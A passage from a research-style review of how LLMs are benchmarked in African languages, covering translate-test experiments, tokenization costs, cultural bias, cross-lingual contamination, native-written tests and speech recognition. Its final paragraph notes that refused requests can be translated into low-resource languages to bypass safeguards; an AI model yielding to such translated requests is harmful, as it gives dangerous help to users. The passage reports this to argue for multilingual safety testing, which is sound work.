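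Testers can avoid the translator by comparing a model's answers to the same question in two languages. On NLI, Hu and colleagues found that when mBERT was right in English, it was right 72% of the time in other languages, and when it was wrong in English, it did about as well elsewhere as guessing. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a score and reports it next to accuracy. If a model makes the same mistakes in every language, it probably lacks the knowledge, but if its answers change with the language, the knowledge isn't carrying over. MuBench covers 61 languages, but Swahili and Afrikaans are the only ones from sub-Saharan Africa.

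### Reading the question or reasoning in the language

A model that fails a Swahili maths problem may have misread it, or understood it but reasoned badly. Adelani and colleagues suspected in 2024 that LLMs reason better in English, but their translate-test changes the language of both the question and the reasoning, so it can't separate these two explanations.

Reasoning models make it easier to separate the two, because they write out their working, usually in English whatever the language of the question. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used this in an experiment on small open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They left the question in its original language but began the model's working with a correct English translation. If this raises the score, the model had misunderstood the original question.

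These are Qwen3-4B's results for Swahili. The maths problems come from a test called PolyMath, which has several levels of difficulty.

| Test | Swahili question | Same, with English translation supplied | English question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, low difficulty | 29.3 | 88.0 | 96.5 |
| Maths, medium | 45.6 | 67.5 | 74.7 |
| Maths, high | 28.8 | 50.4 | 53.9 |
| Science and technology questions | 53.6 | 73.5 | 77.0 |

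The translation closed most of the gap on every test, and 87% of it on the easiest maths. Oddly, the model did worse on easy Swahili problems than on medium ones. The easy ones are probably word problems, where a model that misreads the text has few formulas to help it. In one problem, Qwen3-4B ignored that an orange was bad.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether the model had found the right answer but failed to state it in its reply. Taking the answer from the model's working instead raised the score on easy Swahili questions only from 29.3 to 31.7, so such failures were a minor problem.

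This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because only the translation changed. Kang and colleagues also report a correlation across ten languages and five models. The better a model translated a language into English, the closer its maths scores in that language came to those in its best language (*r* = 0.95). But the experiment used only 125 maths problems at each level, and its only language from sub-Saharan Africa was Swahili, the best-resourced language in IrokoBench after English and French. Since the model did its working in English, the experiment also doesn't show how well it would reason in Swahili.

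In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) tested this by instructing open reasoning models to reason in the language of the question and writing the first few words of the reasoning for them. On MGSM, the source of AfriMGSM, reasoning in English generally produced more correct answers, and the advantage was larger in low-resource languages. It was larger still on a set of expert-level science questions.

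Working in English can cause errors, though. Saji and colleagues estimate that in low-resource languages, a group that includes Swahili, 77% of the wrong answers on MGSM came from mistakes in translating the question, compared with 30% in high-resource languages. They say that working in the original language would have avoided these errors, but that is doubtful in many cases, because a model that can't translate a Swahili sentence may not understand it in Swahili either. The 77% is also based on the judgements of another model, GPT-4o mini, although Saji and colleagues compared these with people's judgements.

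*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) likewise found that a 7-billion-parameter model working in English beat a 32-billion-parameter model working in another language. In low-resource languages, models sometimes repeated themselves endlessly and never solved the problem. For Telugu, errors in applying concepts made up 28% of mistakes when the model worked in Telugu and 14% when it worked in English. Training on 1,000 worked examples in a mid- or low-resource language improved results as much as training on 20,000 in English.

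Current models that reason in English can therefore avoid much of the reasoning problem, which leaves misreading as the main obstacle. The experiments haven't shown whether this is also true for Wolof or Ewe.

### Models adapted to African languages

If a shortage of text causes low scores, adding text should raise them. Researchers test this with continued pre-training, in which they train a finished model further on text in the languages of interest. This works for encoders, as AfroXLMR-76L, made by continuing XLM-R's pre-training, did far better than XLM-R on AfriXNLI.

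*Lugha-Llama* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B further on WURA, a collection of African-language text. AfriMMLU scores rose by up to 8 points, with the largest gains in Igbo, and stayed about the same in languages that WURA doesn't include. This is the best evidence that training text affects scores, because the starting model was the same for every language and the gains came in the languages with new text.

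Some versions of Lugha-Llama were trained with English text in place of 40% of the African text. English educational pages raised the AfriMMLU score further, and English maths pages raised the AfriMGSM score. An 8-billion-parameter model evidently also lacks some school knowledge in any language, which it can learn in English and use in Igbo or Zulu.

Continued pre-training can also make a model worse at some tasks. LLaMaX is Llama 3 8B with further training on 100 languages, 13 of them in IrokoBench. Ojo and colleagues found that it scored on average only 1.4 points higher than the original across AfroBench. Its topic classification score rose from 37.0 to 49.8, but its name-finding score fell from 22.7 to zero.

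In the translate-test on IrokoBench's maths problems, Llama 3 8B solved 3.9% of the problems in African languages and 33.4% after translation into English. LLaMaX solved 4.8% and 9.2%. LLaMaX had also become much worse at maths in English, so reading African languages better could hardly raise its score. Some of this loss may come from the simpler set of instructions that its developers used in the last stage of training.

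Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to mix some of the old kind of text back into the training data. *AfriqueLLM* follows Lugha-Llama and compares different mixtures of training data on newer open models.

### Splitting words into tokens

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Because developers build the list largely from English text, common English words usually stay whole. A Shona word like *vakaenda* ("they went") may break into several pieces that don't match its grammatical parts, and the model has to learn what the pieces mean together. This could make a language harder for the model to learn.

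In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured how many tokens a word takes in 20 African languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, an English word takes 1.22 tokens on average and an Amharic word 8.97, or 7.4 times as many. Every African language needed more tokens per word than English with all 11 tokenizers in the main comparison.

To see whether this affects accuracy, Somide compared the number of tokens with GPT-4o's average on the three IrokoBench tasks. Six of the 15 languages are shown here, along with their web text in MADLAD:

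| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English | Web text (megabytes) | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 630 | 69.1 |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 5 | 37.0 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 2,400 | 74.4 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 239 | 63.6 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | 749 | 63.9 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 509 | 59.3 |

Wolof and Swahili need almost the same number of tokens, but GPT-4o's scores in the two languages differ by 37 points. Across all 15 languages, the correlation between token count and score was 0.04.

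Somide concludes that splitting and accuracy are unrelated, and that a developer can choose a cheaper tokenizer without a predictable loss of quality, but the data support a weaker conclusion. With 15 languages, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and Amharic is the only language not written in Latin letters. Tokenization clearly isn't the main reason for Wolof's low scores, but Amharic might score higher with a better tokenizer. Changing a model's tokenizer also means retraining it, so comparing languages within GPT-4o can't show the effect of a change. Testing that properly would require training two models on the same text with different tokenizers. Somide cites a 2025 study by Ndomba and colleagues in which tokenizers built for a single language sometimes beat multilingual ones on African-language tasks.

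The effect on cost is easier to establish, because companies charge by the token. Somide estimates that handling a million queries a month with GPT-5's tokenizer would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. A model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once can read about 105,000 English words but only 14,000 Amharic ones.

These estimates assume that a word carries the same amount of meaning in every language, but Shona expresses "they went" in one word, so its real multiple over English is probably smaller than the 2.15 that Somide gives. The estimates also assume that the model writes all its output in the user's language, while a reasoning model usually does its reasoning in English, where the multiple doesn't apply. The tokenizer makes a big difference for Amharic, and Google's Gemma 4 uses only about 2.5 times as many tokens per word as it does for English.

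## What a score says about capability in a language

GPT-4o answered 67% of AfriMMLU's questions correctly in Hausa and 87% in English. The Hausa score measures how often the model picks the right letter when given an English instruction and a Hausa question from one of five subjects. To conclude from this score that the model is generally capable in Hausa, a clinic that wants a Hausa assistant would have to assume that the questions cover knowledge Hausa speakers need, that the model did not see them in training, and that a model that picks the right letters can also write and talk well in Hausa.

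One way to check is to see whether equal AfriMMLU scores predict equal scores elsewhere. GPT-4o does equally well on AfriMMLU in Igbo and Shona. Alhanai and colleagues ran the same model on their translations of MMLU's medical sections and Winogrande, and on the reading test Belebele:

| GPT-4o, % correct | Igbo | Shona | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMMLU | 67.2 | 67.6 | 87.4 |
| Clinical knowledge | 63.0 | 80.4 | 89.8 |
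| College medicine | 58.4 | 76.9 | 84.4 |
| Virology | 44.0 | 53.0 | 60.2 |
| Winogrande | 60.7 | 69.5 | 83.9 |
| Belebele | 71.3 | 81.0 | 95.9 |

GPT-4o's AfriMMLU scores would lead a clinic to expect the same quality in Igbo and Shona. On clinical knowledge, however, it scores 17 points higher in Shona, a gap too large to attribute to chance even with 299 questions. A weaker Igbo translation of the medical questions could explain part of the gap, but Shona also leads by 10 points on Belebele, which had different translators. The AfriMMLU score in Igbo was therefore a poor guide to how well GPT-4o would answer medical questions in that language.

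### The case for translated questions

Supporters of translated tests argue that scores are comparable only if every language gets the same questions. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages, including Afrikaans, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8% in English and 71.9% in Swahili. Harder Swahili questions can't explain the eight-point gap, because the questions are the same.

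Tests written separately for each language don't control for difficulty. *INCLUDE* (2024) collects real exam questions in 44 languages and acknowledges that the exams may differ in difficulty between languages, and within one language if they come from different sources.

The argument assumes that translation leaves the difficulty unchanged. Xuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to translate and a second model to check, then had professional translators rate a sample in 15 languages on a scale of 1 to 5. Accuracy averaged 4.68 in French, 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba. The ratings are good but lowest in the languages where models also score lowest, so translation may account for some of the measured gap.

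Scores that can be compared across languages help developers measure how much less capable a model is in Yoruba than in English. They matter less to a Yoruba speaker who wants to know whether the model can help with a tenancy dispute or a sick goat, topics that an American exam may not cover.

### Whose knowledge the questions test

*Global MMLU* (2024), the paper behind the Global-MMLU test, found that 28% of MMLU questions need cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge, and that 86.5% of these concern Western culture. On those figures, about a quarter of MMLU tests knowledge of the West, and translating the questions into Hausa doesn't change that.

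Han and colleagues also checked MMLU for cultural problems when they built MuBench, but they flagged only about 2% of the translated questions. They used a different criterion, asking GPT-4o to find questions that conflict with the target culture or whose answer changes in translation. A question about how many judges sit on the US Supreme Court (an invented example) would pass this check because the answer is the same in every language, but answering it takes knowledge of the US. They then removed each flagged question from all 61 languages, which makes the comparison cleaner but doesn't add questions about the places where the other languages are spoken.

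AfriMMLU avoids much of the problem by testing subjects such as elementary mathematics and international law. *Uhura* (2024), the source of AfroBench's science questions, is more exposed to it because, besides school science, it includes a translation of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Hausa speakers may have other misconceptions about health or law, and a model could repeat those and still score well.

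Alhanai and colleagues measured how much cultural mismatch lowers a score. In one Winogrande question, two women disagree about a dance track called Sandstorm, and the model must work out which one bought a ticket to a jazz concert. Two raters per language judged whether a typical speaker would find each question strange, incoherent or disrespectful. Both raters found 74% of the questions normal, and 21% seemed odd to at least one rater.

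GPT-4o scored 3.3 points higher on the normal sentences than on the odd ones, averaged over 11 languages. Some of the sentences are odd in English too, so Alhanai and colleagues subtracted the difference between the same two groups in English, which left 3.0 points. The result ranged from −2.3 in Igbo to +15.6 in Sepedi and was positive in only seven languages. They describe this as evidence that cultural relevance significantly influences accuracy, but the effect on the overall score is small. Only about a fifth of the questions were odd, so dropping them would raise GPT-4o's average by less than a point, while its gap to English on this test was 19 points. Winogrande tests common sense, though, and cultural mismatch could matter much more in a test of facts.

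### Questions the model may have seen before

The English originals of AfriMMLU's questions have been online for years, with their answers. If a model's training data included them, it may have memorised the answers. Given a question in Hausa, it may understand enough to match it to the English original and recall the answer without being able to work it out. If the translators kept the options in their original order, the letter of the correct answer would also be the same.

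This kind of contamination can raise the Hausa score, making the model look more knowledgeable than it is. But it probably raises the English score more, because the English question matches the memorised text exactly, and the gap to English then looks larger than it should. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) suggests that MGSM, the source of AfriMGSM, may have this second problem, because researchers suspect that models have seen the English maths problems. But correcting translation errors and improving how the scoring program read answers closed much of the gap, so contamination was probably not the main cause there.

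Two experiments show that memorised answers can cross between languages. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained two open models on translated test questions until they memorised them, then tested the models on the English originals. Llama 3 8B scored 63.8% on English MMLU before this training. Afterwards it scored:

| Language of the memorised questions | English MMLU score |
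|---|---|
| Spanish | 80.6 |
| Italian | 79.9 |
| French | 79.2 |
| Chinese | 71.1 |
| Korean | 68.1 |
| Japanese | 66.2 |
| German | 65.3 |
| English | 98.0 |

Apart from German, the European languages carried over better than the Asian ones. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because the European languages share more pieces of words with English.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, ran a similar test with Arabic, which is unrelated to English. They fine-tuned four small models on English MMLU training data, with or without Arabic translations of the test questions. With all the Arabic questions included, English scores rose for all four models, including by 11 points for Mistral 7B and 3 points for Qwen3 1.7B. Two standard detection methods mostly missed the contamination because they check for signs that a model has memorised the English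 wording.

Both experiments test transfer from a translation to the English original. For AfriMMLU the important direction is from English to Hausa, which does not seem to have been tested as directly. Abbas and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recalled memorised English text when prompted in other languages, including low-resource ones, so some transfer is likely. It should be strongest in languages the model reads well, such as Swahili, and negligible in languages it can barely read.

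Yao and colleagues also devised a test that could be used on AfriMMLU. They replaced the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This should make the question easier for a model that understands it, because the new options are often irrelevant. But a model that has memorised the answers has trouble choosing, because it has memorised every option as correct. The Hausa version of AfriMMLU already contains all the options needed, so the test would require no translation.

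Translation tests such as FLORES are less affected when only their English sentences leak into training data. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) trained models on machine-translation test data to measure how much their scores rose. An 8-billion-parameter model translating from English into German had a BLEU score of 31.0 with no contamination, 31.6 after training on only the English sentences, and 40.6 after training on the English and German sentences together. The FLORES translations are also public, however, so a model could have trained on both.

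Even careful developers can't rule out contamination, because copies of public tests spread. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends keeping some test sets private and replacing questions regularly. XTREME, IrokoBench and AfroBench are all built on public data.

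### Tests written by speakers

Questions written by speakers of a language avoid translationese and are less likely to have an English copy online. AfroBench includes one such test, AfriQA. Ojo and colleagues describe its questions as being in an African language and the passages that contain the answers as being in English or French. AfriQA therefore tests whether a model understands a question in Yoruba, but not whether it can read a passage in Yoruba.

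Newer tests cover more local knowledge. *Global PIQA* (2025), built by more than 350 researchers, tests everyday common sense in 141 language varieties. More than half of the questions in its natively written part mention local foods, customs or traditions. In *AfriNORM*, Gali, Belay and colleagues (2026) present multiple-choice scenarios about African social norms and taboos. They argue that most existing tests measure fluency and miss cultural competence. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) extends INCLUDE to 91 languages and labels the regional knowledge each question needs, so that researchers can separate it from language ability.

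Language ability and cultural knowledge need to be separated because a native test measures both. If a model fails a Hausa question about a wedding custom, it may have misread the Hausa or may not know the custom.

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, designed a test to tell these apart. Native speakers wrote 100 questions in Nigerian languages, mostly about population and health statistics, such as Nigeria's fertility rate. The questions exist in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Nigerian Pidgin and English, and the team also adapted them to the United Kingdom and the United States. A model therefore gets the same question about three countries in five languages. These are the average scores of eight models:

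| Language of the question | About Nigeria | About the UK | About the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1 | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| Yoruba | 11.2 | 27.5 | 26.6 |

In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the UK and the US. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered scores by 9 points on Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on the UK and the US. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language. They are right about Nigerian statistics, but the language effect is small there only because the English scores were already low. Switching to Yoruba reduced the number of correct answers by a little under half for each country.

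The average also combines models that language affected very differently. Claude Opus 5 scored 28% on the Nigerian questions in English and 24% in Yoruba, a difference of four questions, while Mistral Large 3 fell from 17% to 2%. The strongest models usually lacked the fact in every language, but language was still a serious obstacle for weaker ones.

Afolabi and colleagues also repeated the test with the question in a Nigerian language and the answer in English. The average rose by only 1.9 points in Yoruba and 0.5 in Pidgin, and it fell slightly in Hausa and Igbo. They infer that a model that fails a Nigerian question in Yoruba doesn't know the fact, but the question was still in Yoruba and the model could have misread it. The same models scored 9 points higher when the question was in English. Misreading the question probably accounts for most of the loss, as it did in the Swahili maths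 experiments.

The subject of the questions affects the score even more than the language does. Afolabi and colleagues wrote English questions about all 54 African countries and gave them to Claude Opus 5, which got 96% right on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on official statistics. Someone who tested only capitals and landmarks would conclude that the model knows Africa well. Statistics are an extreme case, since many people would look the numbers up, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report.

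*Afri-MCQA* (2026) covers everyday culture in 15 African languages, with questions that native speakers wrote in both English and their own language. According to Afolabi and colleagues, it found that language was the main obstacle. The two results are compatible because models' training data includes a lot about African food and music, mostly in English, so they lose access to that knowledge in Yoruba or Hausa. But they have learned few of the statistics in any language.

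### When the same models take both kinds of test

The cheaper translated tests would be enough for choosing a model if they ranked models in the same order as native tests. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open models on both machine-translated MMLU and native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both tests order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The third column below converts τ into the approximate share of pairs that both tests put in the same order.

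| Native test | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Shared models in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 94% | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 94% | 5 |
| Lithuanian exams (INCLUDE) | 0.87 | 94% | 5 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 92% | 4 |
| Danish citizenship test | 0.82 | 91% | 3 |
| Estonian exams (INCLUDE) | 0.72 | 86% | 3 |
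| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 76% | 3 |

Translated MMLU was a good substitute for school and professional exams but a poor one for tests of local facts. High agreement is partly expected because the models ranged from under 1.7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and big models beat tiny ones on almost any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score helped predict the native score after accounting for a model's size and Belebele score. It clearly helped for four of the seven tests. The evidence was weaker for the Danish citizenship test and the Estonian part of INCLUDE, and the translated score did not help significantly for the Swedish facts test. The Swedish test was the only one without answer options, which may partly explain the result.

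The models ranked in almost the same order on the culturally sensitive questions in translated MMLU as on the neutral ones, with τ between 0.91 and 0.94. Western content evidently has little effect on which model ranks higher, even if it makes the test less relevant to users.

All five languages have far more text online than Hausa, and the translations came from DeepL, a commercial system. The African suites include both natively written and translated tests but were not designed to compare them. The open model Aya-101 beat GPT-4o by 19 points on the natively written AfriQA, while GPT-4o beat Aya-101 by 30 points on the translated AfriMMLU. AfriQA requires answers in a strict format, which probably explains much of the reversal. A proper African version of Thellmann and colleagues' study would need many models and native exams in, say, Hausa and Yoruba.

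Agreement on rankings doesn't show whether the gap to English changes. Most native tests have no English version, so they can't measure that gap. Global PIQA partly solves this by adding a second set of questions, with little cultural content, translated into 131 language varieties. Accuracy on these differed by up to 68 percentage points between languages, so large gaps can appear even when the questions are the same and require little local knowledge.

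### Abilities that multiple choice leaves out

A model can score well on AfriMMLU without writing any Hausa. Testing its writing is harder because someone has to judge it, and using another model as the judge is risky. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) studied tutoring answers in ten African languages and had both native speakers and GPT-5.2 rate 100 of them. The speakers usually gave higher marks than GPT-5.2, especially for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy, and the disagreement was greater in Yoruba and Zulu than in Amharic, Somali or Oromo. A leaderboard that used GPT-5.2 as its judge could have understated the quality of the Yoruba answers.

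Test sets normally use one written standard, while speakers vary in dialect and spelling. In an invited talk at the *7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing* (2026), Felermino Ali listed spelling differences between dialects, loanwords and switching between languages as obstacles to translation into Mozambican languages. A model that does well on the standard spelling in FLORES may do worse on a text message that spells words differently.

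Many Africans mix languages within a conversation or even a sentence. MuBench has a mixed-language version, and Han and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably better at it. But this version switches random parts of each question into other languages. In one example, a sentence about a Spanish king is in Arabic and the possible birthplaces are in Russian, Thai, Chinese and other languages. People don't write this way, and a Nigerian's mix of Hausa and English could be much easier or harder for a model.

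For some languages, speech matters more than text. A paper at the same workshop describes Bambara, with more than 15 million speakers, as a mainly oral language that few people can write. *AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognition in 20 languages spoken in Africa, using the word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100% if the model adds a lot of words. The table shows these error rates, where lower is better, beside GPT-4o's AfriMMLU scores, where higher is better.

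| Language | GPT-4o on AfriMMLU | GPT-4o speech errors | Gemini 3 Flash speech errors | Sahara v2 speech errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 77.4 | 74.0 | 15.8 | 11.5 |
| Hausa | 67.2 | 118.6 | 31.4 | 19.5 |
| Igbo | 67.2 | 112.2 | 50.0 | 23.2 |
| Sesotho | 67.4 | 158.2 | 161.4 | 19.8 |
| Yoruba | 61.2 | 101.1 | 27.4 | 17.7 |

The preview audio version of GPT-4o had an error rate of 9.6% in English. In Hausa its transcripts were useless, although the text model answered two-thirds of the Hausa exam questions. Gemini 3 Flash was much better in most languages but failed completely in Sesotho. Sahara v2, a specialised speech model, did best in all five, but it comes from Intron, which employs several of AfriVox's authors and supplied some of the test recordings. Awobade and colleagues removed accents before scoring, so a wrong Yoruba tone mark didn't count as an error.

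Alhanai and colleagues acknowledge that translated benchmarks may not reflect what speakers of African languages would use a model for. A farmer's question about a crop disease, for example, may involve a voice message, local plant names, a follow-up question and advice that suits the local market. AfriMMLU tests none of these directly, and a model could handle one well and another badly.

A capability score doesn't show whether a model's safeguards work in the language. The Frontier Model Forum found in July 2026 that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. According to its brief, developers rarely do safety training outside English, and then only in a few high-resource languages. A user may be able to get a harmful answer by translating a request that the model would refuse in English. In one joint exercise led by Singapore,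 government bodies from several countries, including Kenya, translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The models were consistently weakest at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, especially outside English. Automated judges also disagreed with human experts in several languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* uses AfroBench-Lite tasks that test whether a model can do what a user asks, not whether it should refuse. As models get better at Hausa or Yoruba, they can give more useful answers to harmful requests in those languages, so a rising AfroBench score makes safety tests in them more urgent.
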